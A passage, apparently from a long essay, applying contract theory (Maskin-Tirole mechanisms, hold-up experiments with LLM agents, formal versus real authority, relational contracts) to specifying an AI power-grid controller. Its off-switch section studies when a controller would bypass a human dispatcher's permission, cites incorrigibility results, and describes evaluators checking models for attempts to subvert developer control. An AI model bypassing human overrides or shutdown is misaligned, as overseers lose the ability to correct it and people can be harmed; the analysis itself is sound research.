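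The parties to the grid specification did not foresee that data centres would react to the controller's price signals. They could still have agreed, without mentioning data centres, that in any uncovered case they would choose the response worth most to the three of them together and give the developer 40% of the gain. But each party would gain by misreporting what a response is worth to it, and no arbitrator could check the reports.

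Maskin and Tirole's answer is a game of reports, challenges and fines, which builds on work by John Moore and Rafael Repullo. Once the case has arisen, one party lists the possible responses and states what each is worth to everybody. Another party may challenge the list by naming a feasible response it omits or an impossible one it includes. The challenger may also dispute a stated value by offering a choice that only a liar would take. To save work, the parties can start with a proposal for a single response and play the full game only if someone pays a small fee to reject it.

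Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012) give a small example in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, adapted here to the grid. The developer has written a software patch worth either £14 million or £10 million to the operator. Both parties know which, but no court can find out. The contract sets the price equal to the value.

1. The operator reports the value. If it reports 14, it pays 14 and the game ends.
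2. If it reports 10 and the developer does not object, it pays 10.
3. If the developer challenges the report, the operator pays a fine of 9 to a third party and receives a test offer to buy the patch for 6.
4. If the operator accepts the offer, the developer gets the 6 and the fine as well.
5. If the operator refuses, the developer pays a fine of 9 to the third party, and a coin toss decides whether the operator gets the patch for nothing.

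Suppose the patch is worth 14 and the operator reports 10. Once challenged, the operator must pay the fine of 9 whatever it does next, so it compares 14 − 6 = 8 from the test offer with 14/2 = 7 from the coin toss, and accepts the offer. The developer ends up with 15 instead of 10, so it will challenge. Lying therefore leaves the operator with 14 − 9 − 6 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would have got by reporting honestly.

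If the patch is really worth 10, the test offer yields 4 and the coin toss 5, so an honest operator would refuse the offer. The developer would then lose 9, so the developer does not challenge. The operator tells the truth in both cases, and nobody pays a fine.

The developer now has the right incentive to invest. If raising the patch's value from 10 to 14 costs 3, the developer will do it, because the price rises by 4. If the two parties instead bargained afterwards and split the value evenly, the price would rise by only 2 and the developer would not invest.

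A similar game can give both sides the right incentive at once, as Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, shows. Let v be the patch's value to the operator, which the developer's research raises, and c the developer's production cost, which the operator's preparations lower. After truthful reports of both, the operator pays

p = v + c + k,

where k is a fixed (and here negative) number that divides the surplus. Before the costs of investment, the developer gets p − c = v + k and the operator gets v − p = −c − k. Each keeps the whole benefit of its own investment. This contract therefore removes the trade-off between the two parties' incentives in Grossman and Hart's theory.

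### What reports cannot recover

The game can extract only information that affects how the players now value the available responses. Maskin and Tirole give the example of a widget that comes out blue if its maker worked hard and red if the maker shirked. The buyer doesn't care about the colour. If the parties had foreseen the colour difference, they could have tied the maker's pay to it. If they didn't foresee it, the players' reports cannot replace the missing clause, because the colour doesn't change anyone's preferences about what to do next.

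Many facts about a grid are of this kind. A log entry may show that the developer skipped a test without changing which districts it would be best to cut off tonight. If the agreement did not mention such logs beforehand, no later game in which the parties report on payoffs will make the developer reveal them.

The theorem also covers only the welfare of the people who play, so somebody would still have to decide whether anyone plays on behalf of the households.

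Maskin acknowledges that real parties may be unable to forecast their payoffs. For a grid, they would need at least a rough probability distribution over the costs of events that nobody has imagined. Engineers may be able to estimate one for ordinary equipment failures, on which they have decades of records, but they could hardly do so for a new kind of interaction between AI systems.

### Renegotiation undoes the fines

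The fines work only if the parties would pay them. In the earlier example, the operator lied about a patch worth 14. If it refuses the test offer, the developer owes 9 to a third party, but just before the payment the two could agree to split the money instead. The operator would then expect 7 + 4.5 = 11.5 from refusing, compared with 8 from accepting. So it refuses, and the developer loses 4.5 instead of gaining 15. A developer that foresees this does not challenge the operator, so the operator can lie without penalty.

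Making the developer pay its fine to the operator would only increase the reward for refusing. Segal's result that elaborate contracts gain the parties almost nothing also depends on renegotiation.

Maskin and Tirole reply that rational parties should be able to prevent renegotiation. The parties could register the contract publicly and play the game before an arbitrator. They could also agree that whoever reveals a secret second contract collects a large penalty from the other, which would make both afraid to sign one. Hart pointed out to them that the parties might evade a ban by trading through a middleman.

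Maskin's other remedy is a random fine. A developer whose challenge fails either pays 100 or receives 100 from the operator, with equal probability. The operator gains nothing on average by making a valid challenge fail, but the gamble is a severe punishment for a developer that dislikes risk. Maskin shows that if both parties dislike risk, this version reaches the best outcome even when they can renegotiate.

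Hart concedes much of this in his Nobel lecture. To rescue the original theory, one must assume that the parties do not mind risk, cannot use third parties and can always renegotiate after the contract's procedures have finished. He calls these assumptions strong and is uncomfortable with them. On a grid, some of them are plausible. A large company may be almost indifferent to a gamble over a few million pounds, and a public safety body could hardly take part in a lottery for much larger sums.

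### Small doubts about what others know

The example assumes that both parties know the patch's value, that each knows the other knows it, and so on indefinitely. Aghion and colleagues show that honest reporting can fail if this assumption is relaxed even slightly. Suppose each party has a private reading of the value that is almost always right, and the operator's is more reliable. If the operator always reported honestly, a report of 10 would persuade the developer that the value was 10, even if the developer's own reading was 14, so the developer would not challenge the report. But an operator that expected this would also report 10 after a reading of 14. Therefore, however small the chance of error, there is no equilibrium in which the operator reports honestly always, or even nearly always.

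A different pattern of errors also allows an equilibrium in which the operator reports 10 whatever its reading and the developer never objects. Aghion and colleagues prove that every game of this general type can have bad equilibria like this one if the rule it enforces lacks a property called Maskin monotonicity. If a monotonic rule picks an outcome in one situation, it must also pick that outcome in any other situation where nobody ranks it lower. Nobody finds a sale at 10 less attractive when the patch is worth 14, so a monotonic rule would have to keep the price at 10. Any rule that makes the price follow value therefore lacks the property, as do most of the rules that interest contract theorists.

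The proof shows that some patterns of tiny errors cause the failure, but real errors may follow other patterns. *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation* (2016), a Bank of England working paper, argues that each party typically knows its own preferences better than anyone else does, and considers only a narrower class of doubts. However, the honest report in the example fails even though the better-informed operator is reporting its own value.

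When only the buyer knows the value, Aghion and colleagues find that ownership matters again. A seller that owns an asset has an outside option, which can lead to nearly efficient investment where contracts without one cannot. This applies directly to AI specifications because a developer will often know things about its controller that the safety body does not.

### People retaliate

In *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2014) had people play the game in a laboratory. A seller could make a costly effort to raise the value of a good, the buyer reported the value, and the seller could challenge the report. If a buyer reported 100 for a good worth 200 and the seller challenged, the test offer might be 105.

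Most buyers understated the value by a small amount, and sellers seldom challenged these lies. When sellers did, buyers refused the test offer about 80% of the time, although accepting would have earned them more money. Both sides then paid fines and no sale took place. Given the choice, most pairs opted out of the game.

Fehr and colleagues attribute the refusals to retaliation against a challenge that had just cost the buyer a large fine. Random mistakes do not explain the refusals well, because confused buyers would also have accepted offers they should have refused. Two weeks earlier, the participants had answered a questionnaire about how readily they repay unkindness, and the buyers with the highest scores were more likely to tell small lies. A smaller fine did not solve the problem. Buyers told the truth only 34.5% of the time and refused 65% of test offers after small lies, and only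 36% of pairs kept the game when they could leave it. *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2017) reports a related experiment that also found a substantial number of lies, even when both sides knew the value perfectly.

Better designs have since weakened this objection. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) designed a new mechanism that took retaliation into account and produced high rates of truth-telling. In *Getting Dynamic Implementation to Work*, Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023) developed one in which the parties report simultaneously. In theory, it still works when the parties have small doubts, and it induced truth-telling well in the laboratory. They also found that people were willing to use it when given the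 choice.

Almost nobody seems to write such contracts, which remains a puzzle. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, Hart knew of no example in practice. He attributes this to people not being fully rational. He does not think judges are to blame, because many judges are clever and would eventually have learned to enforce these contracts.

### Would automatic enforcement help?

In a footnote, Maskin suggested a way to stop the parties from renegotiating a random fine. The party in his model who corresponds to the operator would answer the test offer by pressing a key on a computer, which would draw the fine immediately. Extending this to machine-checked specifications is an inference, but several parts of the reporting game do look easier to run in software.

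The parties could deposit the fines beforehand, so that a program could transfer them before anyone could make a side deal. A verifier could check whether a proposed pattern of power cuts was feasible and permitted, which is what Maskin and Tirole require of a court. Software agents acting for the parties could finish a round of reports and challenges in seconds, though that may still be too slow for the first moments of a shortage.

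A verifier could still check a pattern of cuts only against the world model, which may be wrong, and it could not observe what the pattern is worth to the developer. A program also prevents renegotiation only if the parties cannot replace it. If the developer and the operator can agree to amend the program, they can agree to cancel a fine. A safety body with the signing key could refuse to approve that amendment, but the scheme would then depend on who holds the key, so the allocation of control would still matter.

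### Options, a simpler remedy

An option contract can protect an investment without reports or fines. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit to one buyer. Adaptation raises the unit's value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and nobody else wants it. Without a contract, the buyer names a price after the seller has decided whether to adapt. The seller would accept a price near zero by then, so it does not adapt the unit, and the pair lose a net gain of $4,000.

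A contract could give the buyer an option to purchase the unit at $15,000 and rule out any other sale. The buyer will use the option if the unit has been adapted and is worth $22,000, but not if it is unadapted and worth $10,000. The seller therefore adapts it, and each side earns $7,000. In general, the option price must be above both the cost of adapting and the value of the unadapted unit, but below the value of the adapted one.

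The protection disappears if the buyer may let the option lapse and then make its own offer. Once the seller has adapted, the buyer can offer $1,000, and the seller will accept because losing $7,000 is better than losing $8,000. A seller that foresees this will not adapt. In theory, options can survive renegotiation when the investment benefits the investor directly, but here the investment benefits the buyer.

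Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz tested these predictions with people in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (2011). With the binding option, sellers invested in 90.9% of pairs, almost as often as predicted. But they also invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and 67.2% with the renegotiable option, although the theory predicts no investment in either case. Concern for the other side's payoff could explain some investment without a contract, but not the higher rate with the renegotiable option, because the buyer is equally free to set the price in both cases. Hoppe and Schmitz thought the contract had given both sides a sense of what they were entitled to.

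### The same game between AI agents

Yao and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play the game with the same numbers, in thousands of dollars instead of euros. They told each model which company it represented, gave it the full rules and instructed it to maximise that company's profit. Each agent saw the other's moves but not its reasoning. In a control, the prompt also mentioned $15,000 as a common, non-binding price.

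The games used 96 business scenarios, half of them with all the amounts tripled. In one pairing Opus sold to Sol, in another Sol sold to Opus, and in the third Sol played both sides. Each pairing played every scenario under each of five sets of rules, for a total of 1,440 games.

| Rules after the seller decides whether to adapt | Investment predicted? | People who invested | AI agents that invested |
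|---|---|---|---|
| No contract: the buyer names a price | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| As above, with a non-binding reference price | No | – | 0% |
| Automatic sale at $15,000 | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Binding option at $15,000 | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Renegotiable option at $15,000 | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The seller adapted in all 288 games with a binding option and in none of the 864 games with either no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. Every buyer refused to sign a contract for an automatic sale, since a seller with a guaranteed price has no reason to adapt.

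No seller adapted under the renegotiable option, so the games could not show how a buyer would treat one that did. Yao and colleagues therefore told separate buyer agents that the seller had adapted. None of these buyers used the option, and none offered more than $1,000, even for a unit worth $66,000 in the tripled scenarios, so the sellers had been right not to trust buyers.

The instruction to maximise profit might have produced this behaviour by itself, so Yao and colleagues ran another 1,152 games, half with the instruction and half without. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, because the question might have prompted the calculation. Sellers still adapted in every game with the binding option, and never adapted when the option was renegotiable or there was no contract.

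Yao and colleagues also used 384 games with new numbers to test whether the models had simply learned from textbooks that binding options protect investment. In one type of game, the option price was 10 and even the unadapted unit was worth 14, so the buyer would purchase it anyway and adaptation would only add to the seller's costs. None of the 48 sellers in these games adapted. In another type, adaptation would secure the sale at a loss, for example at a price of 21 and a cost of 30. Most of these games ended before the seller had to decide, because one side declined to sign. Opus was the seller in all nine that continued, and it never adapted. The evidence against a memorised rule is therefore good for the first type but thin for the second.

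In another test, the investing agent faced a pricing program. Opus and Sol chose the most profitable investment in all 768 decisions, investing when they could set the price and never when the program set it. When two smaller models could set the price but had only the basic rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up an average of $31,800 of an attainable $137,000, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of $88,900. Luna lost most of its money by offering far more than the program would have accepted.

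### If agents negotiate a specification

Suppose the developer and the operator let AI agents like these decide the terms of their grid agreement and every later dispute. A clause that lets the operator either buy an improvement at an agreed price or propose another price would probably not persuade the developer's agent to invest, though it might well persuade a human manager. Yao and colleagues recommend an option that rules out renegotiation, if the parties can commit to it.

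When a specification is incomplete, the commitment not to renegotiate has a drawback that the experiment leaves out. Suppose an unforeseen event reduces the value of the adapted unit from $22,000 to $13,000. The buyer will not pay $15,000, and the contract forbids any other sale, so a useful unit goes to waste. The parties to a grid specification need to be able to amend it when something unexpected happens. They could still ban renegotiating the price of an improvement they can identify in advance, and give someone the right to decide everything else.

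That choice may matter more between such agents than between people. Like the parties in Grossman and Hart's theory, the agents invested only when a binding term or the power to set the price protected them. People invested fairly often without either protection. However, the results for the smaller models suggest that a party gains less from a control right if its agent cannot use it well.

Agents that ignore insults might also play Maskin and Tirole's game better than people do, because they would accept a profitable test offer after a challenge. The experiment doesn't test this directly. The selling agents accepted prices close to zero, but none had adapted a unit before receiving such an offer, so they had little to resent.

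The game is also much simpler than bargaining over a specification. The prompt listed every payoff, both agents knew whether the seller had adapted, and each had only a few possible moves. The experiment had no third party with a veto and no households. It used only two frontier models, never paired Opus with itself, and compared the models with people who played in a different laboratory setting. Every game ended after at most one sale, so a seller could not punish a buyer by refusing to deal with it again.

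## Formal authority and the information needed to use it

The AI agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment knew every payoff before they decided. A safety official on call during a midnight shortage may have the right to decide but know almost nothing about the controller. Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied this kind of situation in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over the decision *real authority*. Directors who first see a company's annual report when it is ready to sign have formal authority over it, but they usually have to accept what the managers wrote.

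Aghion and Tirole had firms and government bodies in mind, so applying their results to a grid specification is an inference. The grid numbers are again invented.

### How overruling weakens the search for answers

A principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike, and each party knows that at least one of them would be very bad for that party. The principal investigates and, with probability E, learns what every project is worth. The agent does the same with probability e. Both choose how hard to search, and a higher chance of success requires more effort.

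The holder of formal authority picks its own favourite project if it is informed. If only the other party is informed, the holder follows that party's recommendation, because a blind guess could be disastrous, while the other party's favourite is worth something to the holder on average. If neither party is informed, they do nothing.

On the grid, the safety body is the principal, the developer is the agent, and a project is a plan for handling the shortage. The developer gets b from its own favourite plan and, on average, βb from the safety body's, where β lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the safety body's choice suits the developer. Likewise, the safety body gets B from its own favourite plan and αB from the developer's.

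If the safety body has formal authority, the developer expects

Eβb + (1 − E)eb.

With probability E, the safety body makes its own choice, and nothing the developer has learned makes any difference. Raising e by one unit therefore adds only (1 − E)b. If the developer has formal authority, it expects

eb + (1 − e)Eβb,

and one more unit of e adds b − Eβb, or (1 − βE)b. This is larger whenever β is below 1 and the safety body has some chance of being informed, because nobody can overrule a developer that has found its preferred plan.

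Suppose b = 8, β = 0.5 and the effort of searching lowers the developer's payoff by 5e². The developer then chooses e = 0.8(1 − E) without authority and e = 0.8(1 − 0.5E) with it.

| Safety body's chance of being informed | Developer's chance, safety body decides | Developer's chance, developer decides | Neither informed, safety body decides | Neither informed, developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
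| 0% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 25% | 60% | 70% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 40% | 60% | 30% | 20% |
| 75% | 20% | 50% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

A safety body that keeps the right to decide and finds an answer half the time leaves the two parties without an answer more often than if it had not searched. Its chance of finding an answer has to exceed 75% before its search makes up for the developer's lost effort. The bottom row looks safe only because the safety body there never fails. A body that overruled every proposal but understood only half the cases would give the developer no reason to study the other half.

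The safety body may still be right to keep authority, because it also cares which plan the parties use. With B = 10 and E = 0.5, it gets 5 + 2α if it keeps authority and 2 + 6α if it gives authority away. It should give authority away only if α is above 0.75, meaning that the developer's favourite plan is nearly as good for the public as the best one.

Aghion and Tirole let the principal choose its effort too. A principal searches less after giving up authority, because what it learns then matters only if the agent has found nothing. If α is 0.75 and search effort E reduces the safety body's payoff by 10E², handing over authority lowers the safety body's chance of being informed from 29% to 12.5% and raises the developer's from 57% to 75%. The safety body's net payoff rises from 5.1 to 5.8. If α were 0.25, it would fall from 3.1 to 2.0.

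Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ordinary models of monitoring, in which both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, as with tax evasion, and more checking makes the agent behave better. Checking for breaches of the cap T is monitoring of this ordinary kind, so a safety body can do it as often as it likes without discouraging the developer. The discouragement comes from replacing the developer's plan in cases that the specification left open.

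A compromise is to let the agent act without prior approval while the principal can reverse the decision afterwards, but only with difficulty. Because of that difficulty, the principal intervenes only when a lot is at stake, so the agent keeps more of its incentive to search. This would suit a controller that has to act within seconds, though reversing its decision cannot undo a power cut that a hospital has already suffered.

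### Turning formal authority into real authority

In Aghion and Tirole's model, formal authority affects the decision only when both parties are informed, which happens with probability E × e. Suppose the safety body's official has a 5% chance of understanding the midnight surge in time and the developer's engineers have an 80% chance. Formal authority then matters in 4% of such cases. In most of the others, the official approves whatever the engineers recommend. They might recommend rotating cuts among housing districts and sparing the data centres that buy from the developer. Aghion and Tirole also show that a principal with less time investigates less and is more likely to approve a proposal without examining it.

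Even an uninformed official can demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify at once, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. If the information is hard, a principal can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled out the disastrous options. For example, the official could insist on a proof that no hospital loses power under the plan. A verifier can supply that proof, but the proof would assume a world model that has just failed.

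Four things would give the official more control.

| Resource | What the official could do with it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | See that the surge followed the price signals | A forecast of what another plan would do |
| Access to the controller and world model | Test other plans | Staff who know how to run the tests |
| Time to decide | Finish the tests before approving a plan | An acceptable default action in the meantime |
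| Power to stop the system | Refuse a plan without the developer's help | A better plan to put in its place |

The developer controls the first two and may not want to share them. In an extension of the model, the agent can give the principal information that makes its search easier. An agent without authority gains from doing so only if β is greater than e, because it receives βb when the principal becomes informed but gives up the eb it could expect from having its own proposal approved. In the example with α = 0.75, β is 50% and e is 57%, so the developer would withhold its logs. If the developer had formal authority, it would share them, because a better-informed safety body could never overrule it and could help when the developer had found nothing.

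A safety body that wants to keep the final decision therefore needs the original agreement to give it a right to the logs. It cannot count on the developer to volunteer them during a shortage.

### When the AI system is the informed party

The controller may have more information about the shortage than anyone at the developer. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked when such a system would let a person overrule it. In their model, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot is designed to pursue what the person wants but is uncertain about U.

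If the person knows U and permits the action only when U is positive, the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0).

The gain from waiting for the person's decision is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Suppose a plan for cutting districts has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, while waiting is worth 7 because the person stops the plan in the bad cases.

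The result depends on how well the person decides. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability q, waiting is worth 7 − 13q, which is better than acting if q is below 46%. A system that is 95% sure the plan is good gets 8.5 from acting and 9.5 − 10.5q from waiting, so it defers only if the person errs less than about 10% of the time. The more certain the system is that the plan is good, the more accurate the person must be for it to defer. A person who approves everything gives the system no reason to wait, so this incentive to defer also requires a person with real authority.

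Waiting also causes no loss in the model. In the first example, a controller that expected a delay to cause a supply loss worth more than 6 would act at once, even with a perfect human judge.

Later papers relaxed other assumptions. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found that when people make mistakes, a robot that infers their preferences can serve them better than one that follows orders literally, but it can lose this advantage if its model of what they care about is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that programming errors in the robot's set of possible goals can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Carey argued for designs in which obedience depends on much less, such as one small verified module. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) added that a system might not value learning, or might not expect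 that a person's decision will reveal their real preferences.

In the relaxation closest to the grid case, the human and the machine have different private information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), shows that even a machine that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human will then sometimes bypass the off switch.

An invented example shows why. One of two faults has occurred, and only the controller knows which. The controller's plan cuts off the south after fault 1 and the north after fault 2. Only the human dispatcher knows which district has a hospital with a broken generator. The four combinations of fault and district are equally likely, and the dispatcher sees only a request to proceed.

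| Value of the plan | Vulnerable hospital in the north | Vulnerable hospital in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Fault 1: cut the south | 4 | −1 |
| Fault 2: cut the north | −6 | 3 |

If the controller always waits, the dispatcher has to average over the two faults. The dispatcher stops the plan when the hospital is in the north and allows it when the hospital is in the south, for an average value of 0.5. The average value rises to 1.5 if the controller acts at once after fault 1 and waits only after fault 2, because the dispatcher then knows that any request follows fault 2 and judges it correctly. But after fault 1 the controller acts without permission, and half the time it cuts off the vulnerable hospital.

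If the controller could also report which fault had occurred, it could always wait, and the average would be 1.75. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited communication channel can make the machine defer less, even though it never lowers the expected payoff the two sides share.

In all these models, the machine is trying to serve the person who holds the switch. If a developer trained a grid controller to protect sales to data centres, the controller would not have that reason to wait for the safety body.

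### What outside evaluators may see and publish

AI companies have recently begun to admit outsiders who could narrow the information gap. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to Sizov (2026), in a report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

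The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under weaker terms. It disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, although Anthropic redacted nothing.

The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider right than the one it had announced in October. METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it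 listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. The missing evidence matters because the range is so wide. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the redactions turned hard information into soft information for everyone outside the company, who must now decide how far to trust METR.

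A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to build AI could be dangerous. But it is a reason not to publish, and a confidential briefing would carry less of this risk.

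OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access as well, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the resulting pilot to be much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors in November, each with its own scope:

- Apollo Research looks for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
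- METR examines misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce reviews OpenAI's internal alignment tests on site for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

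| | METR at Anthropic, October terms | METR's November assessment | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Extensive internal data, but not unrestricted | Selected models, training records and staff |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories set in advance | Any non-public information | Confidential information |
| Comment on redactions | Yes, including whether they are justified | Yes, including whether findings depend on them | Yes, including their effect on conclusions |

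None of these arrangements appears to let an evaluator stop a training run, block a release or decide a case that the company's safety rules leave open. The evaluators can disagree in public, which has some value. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic still decided what to do next.

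A company may show more to evaluators who have no formal authority over it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent that nobody can overrule has no reason to hide information. The model leaves out the harm an embarrassing report could do to the company, however, and both companies kept some control over what evaluators could publish.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during training or internal use, and that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. A grid safety body that saw only the finished controller would have the same problem, so it could ask to place its own staff with the developer's engineers while they build and revise the world model.

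Those staff would raise the safety body's chance of being informed only if they could pass on what they learned to the official who decides. The grid agreement could let the developer redact the public report while giving that official the full version in confidence. The agreement would also have to give the official a way to act on that information during a shortage, such as a tested backup plan that the control room can start without the developer.

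## Discretion kept in check by repeated dealings

The control room, the safety official and the developer's engineers will probably face more than one shortage together. A party that exploits a control right tonight has to work with the others again next month, and that prospect can restrain it where no court could. An understanding that people keep because they value future dealings is called a *relational contract*. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) gives the example of General Motors and the United Auto Workers, whose 1,700-page contract still had important gaps that informal agreements covered.

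Unlike a term that a court enforces, a relational contract can depend on things that only the parties see, or on cases that would have cost too much to describe in advance. It could therefore govern some uncovered cases that better drafting cannot. The theory is again about firms, so applying it to the grid is an inference. The grid numbers are invented.

### When a promise enforces itself

Suppose the operator decides the order of cuts and has promised to spread them evenly. In return, the developer adapts the controller more than the contract requires. One night the operator could save £3 million in compensation to households by cutting off only the developer's data-centre customers. If it does, the developer will never rely on its promises again, and each side will do only what the contract requires.

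Let g be the one-off gain from breaking the promise, v the yearly value of continued cooperation over the fallback, and δ the weight a party gives to next year compared with this one. A breach costs δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). The promise enforces itself if

g ≤ δv/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ g/(g + v).

With a value of 1, δ must be at least 0.75 if the gain from breaking the promise is 3, and at least 0.9 if the gain is 9. The weight δ reflects both patience and the chance that the relationship survives. Suppose a company values next year's money at 95% of this year's and sees an 80% chance of still working with the other party. Its δ is 0.76, so it would keep the promise when the gain is 3 but break it when the gain is 9.

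The value v can be the whole joint benefit of cooperation, because regular payments can direct most of that benefit to whichever party is tempted to break its promise. A public safety body cannot accept such payments, so it needs its own reasons to value the relationship. The promise must hold even on the night when that temptation is greatest.

Cinemas offer some evidence of this kind of arrangement. In *Relational Adaptation under Reel Authority*, Barron, Gibbons and colleagues studied an exhibitor that decides whether and when to show each film and shares the revenue with distributors. The parties often renegotiate the terms after a film's run ends, in a pattern consistent with rewarding the exhibitor for decisions that raised their joint payoff. A grid operator could likewise decide in seconds and settle payments later, though whoever owed money would be tempted not to pay.

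### Who should decide in a long relationship

In the model by Baker and colleagues, a supplier uses a machine to make a part for one buyer in every period. Suppose good work raises the part's value to the buyer from 60 to 100, and the buyer promises a bonus of 40 for good work. No court can verify the part's quality.

If the buyer owns the machine, it also owns the part, so it can keep the part and refuse the bonus, and its temptation to do so is the full 40. If the supplier owns the machine, a buyer that breaks its promise still has to pay for the part, at a price halfway between its value to the buyer and its value elsewhere. The buyer saves less by cheating, but the supplier is now tempted to demand more than they agreed when the outside value is high, and the buyer is tempted to pay less when it is low. The two parties' largest temptations add up to half the sum of 40 and the range of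 the outside value. If the outside value varies by 20, the total is 30, which is less than 40, so supplier ownership makes the promise easier to keep. If it varies by 50, the total is 45, so buyer ownership does.

Baker and colleagues use this result to explain why companies buy their suppliers when prices are volatile. The value of electricity also swings sharply during a shortage. By the same reasoning, it is risky to let a party that could sell priority then decide who gets power, even if it behaves well in ordinary months.

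Ownership can affect the fallback too. In this model, the parties can sell the machine after a breach, so they always fall back on the best arrangement for one-off deals. Baker and colleagues contrast this with Maija Halonen's model, where ownership never changes, so a bad allocation of ownership leaves the parties with a bad fallback. Halonen's assumption may suit a grid better if the law fixes who decides.

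Suppose the developer and the operator together earn £10 million a year when they keep to their informal agreement. Without it, they earn £9 million a year if the developer has the right to decide, because having that right encourages the developer to adapt the controller, and £7 million if the operator has it. But the developer could gain £9 million in one night by selling data centres a late place in the order of cuts, while the operator could gain only £3 million by abusing its position.

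| Who decides | Joint value without the understanding | Largest gain from abuse | δ needed if the right can change hands after a breach | δ needed if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 9 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Operator | 7 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

In a single deal, the developer should decide, because developer control yields 9 and operator control yields 7. If the two deal with each other repeatedly and δ is 0.8, only the operator's promise is credible, so operator control yields 10 and developer control still yields 9. The operator should then decide, even though neither party's skills have changed. Above 0.9, either party can hold the right. Below 0.5, the developer should hold it, as in a single deal, because neither party's promise would be credible.

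In the last column, the operator's promise is easier to keep because its control works badly without cooperation. Conversely, Baker and colleagues show that a mediocre but tolerable fallback can destroy a better arrangement. Suppose the parties can transfer the right, and engineers improve the default action so that the developer and the operator can together earn 9.8 a year without any understanding. Cooperation then adds only 0.2 a year, and the operator's promise requires a δ of about 0.94. With δ at 0.8, the understanding collapses and the joint value falls from 10 to 9.8. A better formal specification could have the same effect unless it also limits what a party can gain from abuse, as a strict rule protecting hospitals would.

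### Contracts as reference points

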